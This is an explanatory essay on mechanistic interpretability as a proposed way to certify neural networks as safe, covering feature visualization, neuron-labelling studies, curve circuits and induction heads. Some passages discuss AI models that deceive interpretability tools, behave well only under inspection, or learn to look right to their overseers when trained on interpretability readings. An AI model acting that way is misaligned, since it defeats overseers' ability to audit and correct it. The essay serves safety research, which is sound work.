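# Mechanistic interpretability as a proposed route to verifying the safety of neural networks

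## What certifying a network from the inside was meant to achieve

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Neural networks are the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots, and their contents are set by an automatic training procedure rather than written by a programmer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the goal as a complete specification of what a network computes, possibly as explicit as pseudocode (the informal code programmers use to explain algorithms). Much of the motive is safety. Between 2017 and 2022, a group of researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic, of whom Chris Olah is the best known, came to hope that such a specification could show whether any input would lead a model to deceive or manipulate people, a question that testing leaves open.

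### Neurons, weights and the missing source code

A neuron is a small sum. It takes the numbers that other neurons put out, multiplies each by a weight (a number belonging to that one connection), adds a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. For neuron $j$:

$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\,a_i\Big)$$

Here the $a_i$ are the outputs of the neurons feeding it, the $w_{ji}$ are the weights and $b_j$ is the constant. The output $a_j$ is the neuron's activation. (Cutting the sum off at zero is one common choice, ReLU; some networks bend it in other ways.)

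In a made-up example, one neuron outputs 1 when a picture contains wheels, another outputs 1 when it contains windows, and a third takes both outputs as input, with weights of 1 and a constant of −1. Wheels alone give 1 − 1 = 0, windows alone give the same, and the two together give 1. The third neuron therefore computes "wheels and windows", a rough first step toward detecting cars. Real networks stack such neurons in layers, from the input pixels or words to the answer, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its input. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

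The made-up case came with the labels "wheels" and "windows", but a real network has no labels. Training starts from random weights. It measures how wrong the outputs are on some examples, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these two steps an enormous number of times. For a large model, the result is tables of billions of numbers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025), who runs Anthropic, repeats Olah's remark that AI systems are grown more than they are built. He contrasts them with ordinary software, such as a food delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to.

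A developer can print out every weight in a network and still not understand it, much like an engineer who has a compiled program but no source code. Programmers write source code with readable names, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a string of machine instructions without most of those names. Reverse engineering means working back from the binary to something a person can follow. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah treats a network's parameters as the binary and its architecture as the exotic machine that runs it. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compares neurons to a program's variables and weights to its instructions, and adds that one has to know what the variables hold before the instructions make sense.

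The analogy is imperfect. Reverse engineers know that a compiled program has a readable version because it was written as source code, but a trained network never had source code, so whether a readable version of it exists is an empirical question.

### Averages and guarantees

Machine learning normally judges a model $f$ by an average. One draws inputs $x$ from some distribution $D$, scores the outputs, and takes the mean:

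$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\text{loss}(f(x))\big]$$

A certificate would have a different logical form:

$$\text{for every input } x,\ f \text{ does not deliberately do } Y.$$

Olah (2023) argues in *Interpretability Dreams* that safety calls for claims such as "a model will never lie", but machine learning deals in expected values over a distribution. The concern for safety is worst cases and inputs unlike those in the distribution.

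If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of prompts, a tester who runs $n$ independent prompts will see no failure with probability $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A million prompts without a failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above roughly three in a million. A service that answers a billion prompts a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. This bound holds only if users send the same sort of prompts as the tester did. Nor can anyone test every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about $10^{4699}$ different prompts of a thousand tokens.

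Olah made the same complaint informally in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that testing covers only the cases that happen to be in a dataset or that somebody explicitly thought of. A model may also do the right thing for the wrong reason. One that helps people because helping earns reward behaves exactly like one that aims to help, until helping and earning reward require different actions.

Olah includes the word "deliberately" in the certificate because a model that garbles a date has produced a falsehood, and no one expects a model never to do that. He concedes that it is very unclear how to capture deliberate failures. An example from the interview shows why this is hard from the outside. Language models of the time would answer some questions correctly under one phrasing and wrongly under another. To call the wrong answer a lie, one has to know whether the model represented the right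 answer while giving the wrong one, and the output doesn't contain that information. The wording of the certificate therefore already gives the examiner a reason to look at the internals. Amodei says more bluntly that judging deceit from outward behaviour is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists, which may teach you something but is obviously unreliable.

*Transparency and AGI safety* (2021), an outside summary of the work of Olah's team, considers two alternatives to inspecting a network's internals. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them, but they have no guarantee of finding every failure in advance. Formal verification usually requires someone to characterise the space of possible inputs, which seems unworkable for systems that accept almost anything. The essay concludes that understanding the internals seems necessary,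 but admits that this conclusion rests on a failure to imagine alternatives rather than a proof. One reader commented that verification could instead target properties of the program itself, such as how strongly it pursues goals. That seems a fair correction, though interpretability would still be needed to translate "pursues goals" into a statement about weights.

### Olah's views as of 2019

The fullest early statement of what interpretability was meant to achieve is second-hand. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the AI safety researcher Hubinger (2019) wrote up a long exchange with Olah, who then led OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team. Hubinger stresses that everything in the post is an interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Olah accepted it as broadly accurate and wanted colleagues credited as well. The post gives four uses for interpretability, in Olah's order of importance.

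The first aim was auditing. Before releasing a model, its developers would use every tool they had to check what it had actually learned. If it had learned a dangerous proxy for the intended goal, they would discard it and train another. Olah calls this a mulligan, the golf term for a free second shot. Ideally, the checks would run throughout development and catch problems reliably. The Clarity team measured its progress with an "auditing game", in which one researcher tampers with a network and another has to find the change.

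According to the 2019 post, the mulligan works only if the model isn't actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools. The audit would help with the more standard kind of failure, where a model has learned the wrong goal and does nothing to hide it. The condition excludes some, but not all, of what the later certificate was supposed to cover, since a model can lie to its users and still have internals that anyone with the right tools could read. But it does exclude the model that worries safety researchers most, one that behaves well under inspection for the sake of some other goal.

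*Transparency and AGI safety* takes the idea of a second chance further by imagining that one could read all the knowledge in a network's weights. One might then find that an AI built to run a paperclip factory had been learning about biological weapons, and decide not to switch it on. A commenter objected that such a system could come up with catastrophic plans after deployment, so finding nothing dangerous in its knowledge beforehand isn't enough. The reply was that a system with frozen weights can plan only with the knowledge already in them. This holds for a model without access to outside information, but it is much weaker for an agent that can search the web, because the agent can pick up new knowledge without any change to its weights.

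Olah also wanted interpretability to help engineers design systems deliberately, based on an understanding of why they work. Machine learning advances largely by trial and error against benchmarks. Part of the benefit would be that people would become alarmed when this understanding was missing. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood won't object when a bigger one is built without structural analysis, but would notice the omission after seeing the analysis done once. This understanding would probably also speed up AI progress. According to Hubinger, Olah accepted this but was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh it, because designers' understanding could accelerate the field only by replacing blind search.

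Interpretability could also feed back into training. People could reward a model for the process that led to its answer, not just for the answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Olah and co-authors proposed this in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), but warned that training would then optimise the model to look right in the interface, and that the model might end up fooling its makers. Using a tool this way conflicts with using it for auditing. Once the tool's readings have shaped training, a clean reading from it is much weaker evidence, because training has been pushing the model towards clean readings.

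The last use is "microscope AI", in which people would train a model only to predict data, examine its internals to learn what it has learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves rather than have an AI system act. Olah's illustration, as Hubinger reports it, is the difference between Google Translate and an interface giving access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in Google Translate. Olah liked this vision a good deal but thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and he was mostly betting on the other routes.

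### A program as long as the Linux kernel

According to Hubinger, Olah differed from much of the safety community in believing that very strong interpretability is possible at all. The idea is a kind of reverse compilation that turns a neural network into code humans can understand. The code might be gigantic, and Olah compares it to the whole Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which runs to tens of millions of lines. But it would be faithful to the network, and people could read it with enough effort. Olah thought this was possible because networks do seem to learn meaningful features, so someone willing to inspect every neuron could eventually understand the whole network.

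For a certificate, an explanation's faithfulness to the network matters more than its length. Much other interpretability work aims to approximate what a network does in particular cases, which is enough for many purposes but not for certification. An approximation that matches the network on 99.9% of inputs may be wrong on the rare input where the network misbehaves, and a proof about the approximation would not apply to the network there.

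Even a perfect translation of a network into readable code would only be the start of certification. Anyone can read the Linux kernel's source code, and people keep finding security holes in it. To certify the network, someone would still have to define the forbidden behaviour in terms of the translated code and then show that no input triggers it.

By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah was describing a range of outcomes. In the best case, people understand everything inside a very powerful system and can be confident that nothing in it is unsafe. Failing that, they might understand one part, such as the model's social reasoning, well enough to tell whether it is currently being manipulative. Failing that too, they might catch problems with some probability and get a second chance, or at least learn how common such problems are as systems grow more powerful. Only the first outcome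 would certify the whole model. A detector that catches some problems can be well worth having, but a clean result from it only adds to the statistical evidence that the model is safe. Amodei's stated goal of a "brain scan" with a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues is ambitious, but it is also a detector of this kind.

### When the hope took shape

Olah spent four years at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and was second author on the 2015 launch of DeepDream, known for its hallucinatory pictures. In November 2017, *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, showed how to generate an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Google Research's announcement (2017) presented this as a way to visualise what every neuron in a strong vision model detects. Neither the paper nor the announcement promised to certify networks, and the paper stated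 that feature visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Four months later, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* listed several reasons for explaining networks, including confidence about their real-world behaviour, detecting bias and scientific curiosity.

Both articles appeared in Distill, an online journal that Olah helped found. Academic credit in machine learning went mostly to papers that beat a benchmark, and Distill was meant to make careers possible for people who explained models instead. It also had room for the interactive diagrams such explanations need. Olah also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, because he thought they already knew how to study circuits that nobody had designed.

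Hubinger described the auditing aim in a 2019 post, by which time Olah was at OpenAI. In March 2020 the Clarity team and its collaborators turned the reverse-compilation idea into a research programme. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) asked what people would learn if they were willing to spend thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. Olah left OpenAI that December and helped start Anthropic, which made interpretability central to its plans and moved the work from vision models to language models.

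The pictures of 2017 came before the plan to certify networks from the inside. It was September 2022 before researchers at Anthropic wrote out the enumeration argument, which holds that a complete list of a model's features would allow claims about everything the model can do. Eight months later, Olah was still calling it a vague, highly speculative idea. The argument required, among much else, that the parts of a network have meanings a person can find, and the first evidence on that came from studying individual neurons.

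## Finding out what a single neuron responds to

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. But different things can appear together in the same photographs. *Learned Features*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the example of a neuron whose top images all show a dog and a tennis ball. Nobody can tell from these images whether the neuron responds to the dog, the ball or both.

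Feature visualization tries to avoid this problem by generating an image from scratch and gradually changing it until it strongly activates the neuron. If a ball appears in the result, it should be there because it raised the activation, not because balls often appear in photos with dogs. The idea goes back to a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues, but it took years of refinement to produce recognizable images.

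### Gradient ascent on an image

Much of the work used GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), an image classifier that Google trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neuron, with the same weights, at many positions in the image. The copies of one neuron form a channel. Researchers usually visualize whole channels and often call them neurons.

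Write $h_{i,j,z}(x)$ for the activation of channel $z$ at position $(i,j)$ of some layer when the network receives image $x$. Feature visualization looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \Big[\sum_{i,j} h_{i,j,z}(x) \;-\; \lambda R(x)\Big]$$

where $R(x)$ is large for images that look unnatural and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. To visualize a single neuron, one drops the sum and keeps one position.

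The search starts from random noise. A program works out how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the quantity in brackets, which I'll call $J(x)$. It then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x J(x)$$

with $\eta$ as the step size. Training uses the same kind of derivatives, except that there the weights change and here the weights stay fixed while the image changes. For most of its pictures, *Feature Visualization* repeated the step 2,560 times.

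The method also works on the network's outputs. A classifier computes a score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Maximising the probability of "dog" often produces an image that just lowers the scores of the other classes, so the article maximised the "dog" score instead. This gave better images, and the article suggests that another reason may be that probabilities are harder to optimise.

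### Noise, and four ways of dealing with it

Without the penalty, the method fails because it produces an image full of fine static that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't look like anything. The static seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier make a mistake.

The layers that shrink the image as it passes through the network seem to be part of the cause. Some of them apply their neurons only at every second position, and others keep one number for each small block. Some pixels therefore influence the next layer more than their neighbours do. This puts a checkerboard pattern into the gradient, and thousands of steps add that pattern to the image. *Feature Visualization* describes this explanation as incomplete.

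The most direct remedy is to penalise sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, for instance with

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2$$

Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. But the outline of a dog is also a sharp change between neighbouring pixels, so the penalty suppresses real edges along with the noise.

Random transformations preserve edges better. Before each step, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again. A noise pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid loses its effect after a small shift, but an ear remains recognizable.

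Another option is a learned prior. A second network learns to generate realistic images, and the search considers only images that this network can produce. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but it also makes them hard to interpret, because a realistic eye may come from the generator and have little to do with the neuron.

The last remedy changes the coordinates of the search and keeps the same objective. Any image is a sum of waves, from coarse to fine (its Fourier representation), and the program can adjust the strength of each wave instead of the brightness of each pixel. Suppose waves of frequency $f$ have typical strength $s_f$ in photographs. The program adjusts a number $u_f$, and the wave's actual strength is $s_f u_f$. Plain gradient ascent on $u_f$ then moves the wave $s_f^2$ times as far as gradient ascent on the wave itself would. In photographs $s_f$ falls roughly as $1/f$,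 so a wave ten times finer moves about a hundredth as far per step for the same gradient. (The article used Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps, so the exact factor differs.) Fine detail can still build up if the gradient keeps favouring it. The article's method also separates the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs. The article leaves open whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also steer it towards different images.

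The constraints affect how much one can read into the pictures. With no constraints, the method produces patterns that never occur in real life. The strongest possible constraint amounts to choosing real photographs, which brings back the problem of the dog and the tennis ball. The published images lie somewhere in between, so they partly reflect a choice about what images ought to look like.

### The dog's head that was mostly fur

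The pictures showed that neurons in early layers of GoogLeNet responded to edges, and those in successively later layers to textures, patterns, parts of objects and whole objects. But each run of the optimisation produces only one picture, and a neuron may respond to several things, so a single picture can miss some of them.

One channel in a middle layer (number 143 in the layer called mixed4a) shows the problem. Its picture contained eyes and downward-curving edges, and a reasonable person would have labelled it "top of a dog's head". The authors then generated several images at once and rewarded them for differing from each other. For each image $a$ they computed a table $G^a$, with one entry for every pair of channels $p$ and $q$:

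$$G^a_{pq} = \sum_{i,j} h_{i,j,p}(x_a)\,h_{i,j,q}(x_a)$$

An entry is large when the two channels are active in the same places, wherever those places are. The table therefore describes an image's textures more than its layout. Treating each table as one long vector, they added this diversity term to the objective:

$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b\neq a} \frac{G^a \cdot G^b}{\lVert G^a\rVert\,\lVert G^b\rVert}$$

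The term penalises pairs of images with similar tables. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges curving upward, but they all had fur and still activated the channel. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported the idea that the channel responds to fur, although they also included a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate it.

The first label was specific and plausible, but a few more pictures showed that it was wrong. It is less clear how many pictures would be enough to trust the second label. The diversity term can also add irrelevant things to the images, such as stray eyes, because it pushes the images to differ from each other. And some channels, like the one that responded to cats, foxes and cars, don't correspond to a single idea however many pictures one makes.

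### From pictures of neurons to decisions

A picture of what activates a neuron doesn't show how the network uses that neuron. Olah and Satyanarayan pointed out this gap when they announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in 2018. The article first replaced neuron numbers with pictures. For any position in a photograph, it listed the most active channels with a feature visualization of each, so readers saw a picture of a floppy ear instead of "channel 538 is slightly active".

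It then estimated how much each channel contributed to the final answer. The estimate for channel $k$ and class $c$ is the channel's activation times the rate at which the class score rises with it:

$$\text{contribution}_{k\to c} \approx a_k \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{score}_c}{\partial a_k}$$

On a photograph of a Labrador, this attribution method linked the floppy-ear channel to the score for "Labrador retriever". Its formula assumes that the score changes linearly, which is close to true between adjacent layers but more doubtful over many layers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledged that research had found many attribution methods of this kind unreliable.

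Two other observations in the article bear on whether anyone could label a whole network this way. First, words lose information, since "floppy ear" describes several GoogLeNet channels that seem to differ in how long and droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them. Second, the authors thought it would take hours, even for one photograph, to understand the many channels that each affect the output slightly. They reduced this work by merging channels and positions that tend to be active together into a handful of groups, but the groups have to be worked out again for each image.

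A year later, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) studied the combinations of neuron activations that occur in practice, rather than single neurons. They compared neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which reveal less about English than words do. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations of every channel in a layer at one random position in each photograph, which gave a million lists of several hundred numbers. They used a layout algorithm to place similar lists close together on a flat map, then divided the map into cells, averaged the lists in each cell and generated a picture for each average. In the atlas, animal heads shade into fur, then legs, then the ground under the legs.

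The atlas led to some predictions that the researchers could test. One part of it suggested that the network used the same detector for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark". The detector for steam locomotives also seemed to respond to divers' air tanks. The researchers tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the classification switched to the intended class about two times in five. When they could choose the best size and corner for the patch, it worked about half the time.

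This is some of the better evidence from the period, because looking inside the network revealed behaviour that people had no reason to expect. The paper acknowledges that patches found by automatic search work far more reliably, and that many comparisons between classes yielded no useful patch. A more serious problem for certification is that an atlas contains only the activations its sample of photographs produced, so an input unlike any of them may produce a combination that the atlas doesn't include.

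### Testing whether the pictures help

For three years the main evidence for feature visualization was that the pictures looked meaningful to the people making them. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and nine from the opposite end of the channel's activation range. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the range, and picked the one they thought strongly activated the channel. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

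With synthetic images as the reference, ten participants were right 82% of the time, so the images do carry information. But the same people scored 92% and answered faster with real photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. In a second experiment, 23 participants scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs, a wider gap. Experts did no better than lay people. Choosing channels that looked easy to interpret, rather than picking them at random, also made little difference, which answers a common suspicion that the published examples were cherry-picked.

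A defender of feature visualization has a reply. The test used ordinary photographs, in which dogs and tennis balls go together, so a participant who had wrongly settled on the ball would still often choose correctly. The synthetic images were supposed to isolate the cause, and the test gave no credit for that. (Borowski and colleagues argued that ordinary photographs are what people want explained. That's reasonable for most uses, though less so for a certificate that has to cover strange inputs.)

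Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people understood what makes a channel activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a greyish square over a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. For example, someone who knows that a channel responds to a dog's eye should choose the copy with the eye uncovered. The study recruited 323 people online, and two of its authors also took the test as experts.

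| What participants saw first | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67–68% |
| Real photographs, blurred photographs or a mix | 66–67% |

Participants who saw synthetic images scored seven or eight points higher than those who saw no images, but had no clear advantage over those who saw photographs. Always picking the copy in which the main object is less covered, regardless of the channel, scored 63%. Experts did only slightly better than everyone else, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the weak results. The study removes the main reason for preferring synthetic images to photographs, but it doesn't show that synthetic images never isolate what causes a channel to respond. A fixed square is a crude tool for isolating a cause, and results varied a lot from channel to channel.

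Both studies used photographs from the extreme ends of each channel's range, which made the task as easy as possible. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine vision models. No newer or larger model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. For two of the models, they made the task slightly harder by drawing the test photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Scores with real photographs as references fell sharply, and scores with synthetic images fell nearly to chance. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than almost all others, so people who had seen the reference images knew very little about how the unit responds to ordinary images.

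*VITAL* (2025) generates feature visualizations whose activations have a more realistic distribution, and 58 participants found them easier to understand than those of earlier methods. But a clearer picture of what a neuron responds to most strongly still doesn't explain its weaker responses, because a function's values elsewhere generally can't be inferred from the location of its maximum. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found that feature visualizations can mislead about how a network processes natural images, and recommended using them to explore ideas rather than to confirm them.

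### What a neuron's label supports

Labeling a neuron "fur" can mean that fur activates it or that only fur does. These claims are easy to confuse, and an examiner might need either. An examiner who takes an inactive "deceit" neuron as a sign that there is no deceit needs every case of deceit to activate it. Dismissing a neuron as harmless because it is labeled "fur" requires knowing that nothing else activates it.

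*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how the usual check can go wrong even on a dataset of six pictures. Suppose a neuron responds to pets. It is active on the pictures of two dogs and a cat, and inactive on those of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Active images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
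| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Researchers often show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether a label fits them. This doesn't check whether other images that fit the label also activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to pets, and half the animal images in a dataset show pets. The label "animal" then passes the test as well as "pet" does, even though half the animal images don't activate the neuron. A better measure here is the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do either, which gives "pet" the higher score. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 measures give a lower score when a label becomes too narrow or too broad, and only five passed. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) adds that rating the top images also leaves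 a neuron's weaker activations untested.

Overlap measurements show that neurons match human concepts much less neatly than their pictures suggest. Network Dissection, a 2017 method by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, compares the regions of a photograph where a channel is most active with the objects, parts and textures that people have outlined in it. According to *Learned Features*, the method counts a channel as a detector for a concept once the overlap exceeds 0.04. One of GoogLeNet's dog channels scores 0.203, which means that the dogs and the active regions share about a fifth of the area they cover together. In one layer of another network, VGG, 193 of 512 channels matched no concept in the dataset.

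Even a perfect overlap would describe the neuron's behavior only on the images in the collection. A feature visualization adds an image from outside the collection and shows that fur, or something like it, makes the neuron fire. But neither the visualization nor any number of further examples can show that nothing else does. The weights are more promising in this respect, because the connections leading into a neuron determine its response to every possible input, including those nobody has tried.

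## Reading algorithms from the connections between neurons

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three claims which, if true, would let people work out what a network does from its weights:

- Features are the basic units of a network. They correspond to directions in a layer's activations, often to single neurons, and people can understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand those too.
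- Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks. This is the universality claim.

The team meant the claims to be speculative. It compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of those have held up, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

The plan was to study one network, GoogLeNet, neuron by neuron. Distill, which published the resulting articles, put the number of neurons at around 10,000, which is large but manageable for a group. A handful of neurons that seemed to detect curves got the most attention. Almost everyone in the field accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain detectors for things like ears, so curves, which fall between the two in complexity, were a sensible test case. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and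 the neurons are close enough to the input that researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels.

### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The curve detectors are ten neurons in an early layer called 3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in one preferred orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence for this description, four involving showing the neurons images and three involving the weights.

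Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) carried out the image tests in detail in *Curve Detectors*. Feature visualization always produced curves, even when the images were rewarded for differing from each other. The supposed dog's-head neuron had failed this test. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one detector, it gradually stopped activating and the next one in the family started. They also drew artificial curves, the best of which raised a neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference.

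For the remaining image test, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves facing the wrong way. Almost all the images that activated the neuron strongly were curves, but strong activations are very rare. The neuron is active at only about a tenth of positions, usually weakly, and many of the images that activated it weakly didn't look like curves to him. When activations were weighted by size as well as frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output.

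That number is lower than one might expect from the cleanest example in the field. The authors attribute much of the remaining 45% to labelling errors. They have some evidence for this, because tracing an activation back through the previous layer often revealed a faint curve that Cammarata had missed. After hundreds of images, he had started seeing afterimages of curves. The authors claim only that any second function of the neuron must be rare or weak. The neurons are also fragile, because barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift the activation by several standard deviations.

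### What the weights add

The full curve detectors in 3b get much of their input from cruder curve detectors one layer earlier. Write $e_\phi(u)$ for the activation of the early detector with orientation $\phi$ at position $u$ in a 5×5 grid. Considering only these inputs, the full detector with orientation $\theta$ computes

$$a_\theta = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{\phi}\sum_{u} w_{\theta\phi}(u)\,e_\phi(u)\Big)$$

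When the researchers arranged the 25 weights connecting one early detector to the full curve detector in a grid, the positive weights formed a curve. If the early detector has the same orientation as the full one, its weights are positive all along the arc. If it is rotated slightly, the weights are larger at the end of the arc that matches its orientation. If it has the opposite orientation, its weights are negative all along the arc. The rule is to check each point along the curve for a small piece of curve aligned with the tangent.

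In a made-up version with five positions on the arc, each matching piece has a weight of 1, each opposed piece has a weight of −1, and the constant is −2. A complete arc gives 5 − 2 = 3. If only two pieces match, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. An arc bent the wrong way gives −5 − 2 = −7, which the neuron cuts off at 0. The real weights show the same pattern for each orientation, rotated to match, so someone who understands one detector mostly understands the other nine.

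The other weight-based tests concern how later layers use the detectors and whether a person can rebuild them. The neurons that take strong input from curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as expected. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a replacement for the detectors by setting every weight by hand. On artificial curves of many radii and orientations, its neurons behaved approximately like the trained ones. This is probably the most convincing result in the series, because a vague or mistaken explanation would not have produced working weights. The replacement used around 50,000 parameters and, unlike the original, handled changes in colour and texture poorly.

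Even so, the weights don't settle whether *only* curves activate these neurons. Olah and colleagues found no sign of a second cause in the large weights, but they also reported many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand. Small weights can add up. In the made-up example, a hundred extra inputs with weights of 0.05 would together contribute 5, as much as a complete arc. Whether any image activates all hundred at once is a question about the earlier layers, and answering it means understanding those neurons equally well. (The published grids also simplify a little, because they multiply two layers together and ignore a cut-off at zero between them.)

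The neuron-by-neuron study also missed some curve detectors. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) identified them in the same network using sparse autoencoders, a method for finding directions spread over many neurons.

### Dog heads, and whether other networks agree

*Zoom In* describes a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. The network has one set of neurons for heads facing left and a mirrored set for heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other, and later neurons combine them into a detector that responds to either direction. The circuit also takes position into account, so a neuron for "head with neck" responds to the head only on the correct side of the neck. The network could have detected dogs more crudely, by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and the researchers were surprised that training had found something better. They also noted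 more direct connections that bypass the left and right pathways, and postponed detailed analysis of the circuit and weight-editing tests.

The evidence for universality was weaker. The team had seen curve detectors, and neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in GoogLeNet. Some of the networks they checked had learned to classify places instead of objects. But both kinds of neuron detect simple features in early layers, and Olah and colleagues called the evidence anecdotal. To establish universality, researchers would have to show that different networks form the same features, not just correlated ones (a fur detector and a dog detector would often be active together), and then that the same weights connect them.

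"Zoom In" argued that the circuits programme didn't depend on universality, but universality greatly affects how much work the programme requires. If networks share circuits, researchers can catalogue them and reuse the results. Otherwise, they have to start again with each new model, and developers replace their models every few months.

### Induction heads

Carrying the method over to language models meant dealing with a new kind of part. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, every token in the text has its own vector, and each layer adds something to it. Some layers consist of ordinary neurons and work on one token at a time. These are called MLPs. Others consist of attention heads, which move information between tokens. Leaving out a scaling constant, a head adds the following to the vector at position $t$:

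$$\sum_{s\le t} A_{ts}\,W_{OV}\,x_s, \qquad A_{ts} = \frac{\exp(x_t^\top W_{QK}\,x_s)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(x_t^\top W_{QK}\,x_r)}$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from them. This makes the head easier to reverse engineer because researchers can study the two questions separately.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a circuit made of two such heads. A head in an earlier layer records in each token's vector which token came before it. When the current token is A, a head in a later layer, the induction head, uses this record to find the token B that followed the last A, and raises the probability that the model predicts B next. This works for any A and B, including in random sequences that never occurred in training.

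On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models that had developed induction heads were better at finishing the name "Dursleys" once it had appeared. They were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always been followed by "Dursley" until then.

The researchers' larger claim was that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They examined 34 transformers during training and removed individual heads more than 50,000 times. In models with at least two layers, induction heads appeared abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In-context learning rose sharply in the same window, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error). One-layer models can't form the circuit and showed no such rise. When the researchers altered the architecture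 so that a single layer could form it, one-layer models showed the rise too.

In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads at test time eliminated almost all in-context learning, which is strong evidence that the heads are responsible for it. The researchers had no such tests for their largest models, and they describe their evidence for those models as correlational. It rests on induction heads forming at about the same time as in-context learning improved, and they had only 15 snapshots from the whole of training to establish that timing. Something else might have formed in the same window, such as a general ability to combine layers, and caused both changes.

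Induction heads are better evidence for universality than the vision examples, since they turned up in dozens of models of very different sizes. But they are defined by their behaviour, so finding them in many models doesn't establish that the weights match. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) partly explains why training produces this circuit. It proves that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the induction head.

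### A circuit for choosing between two names

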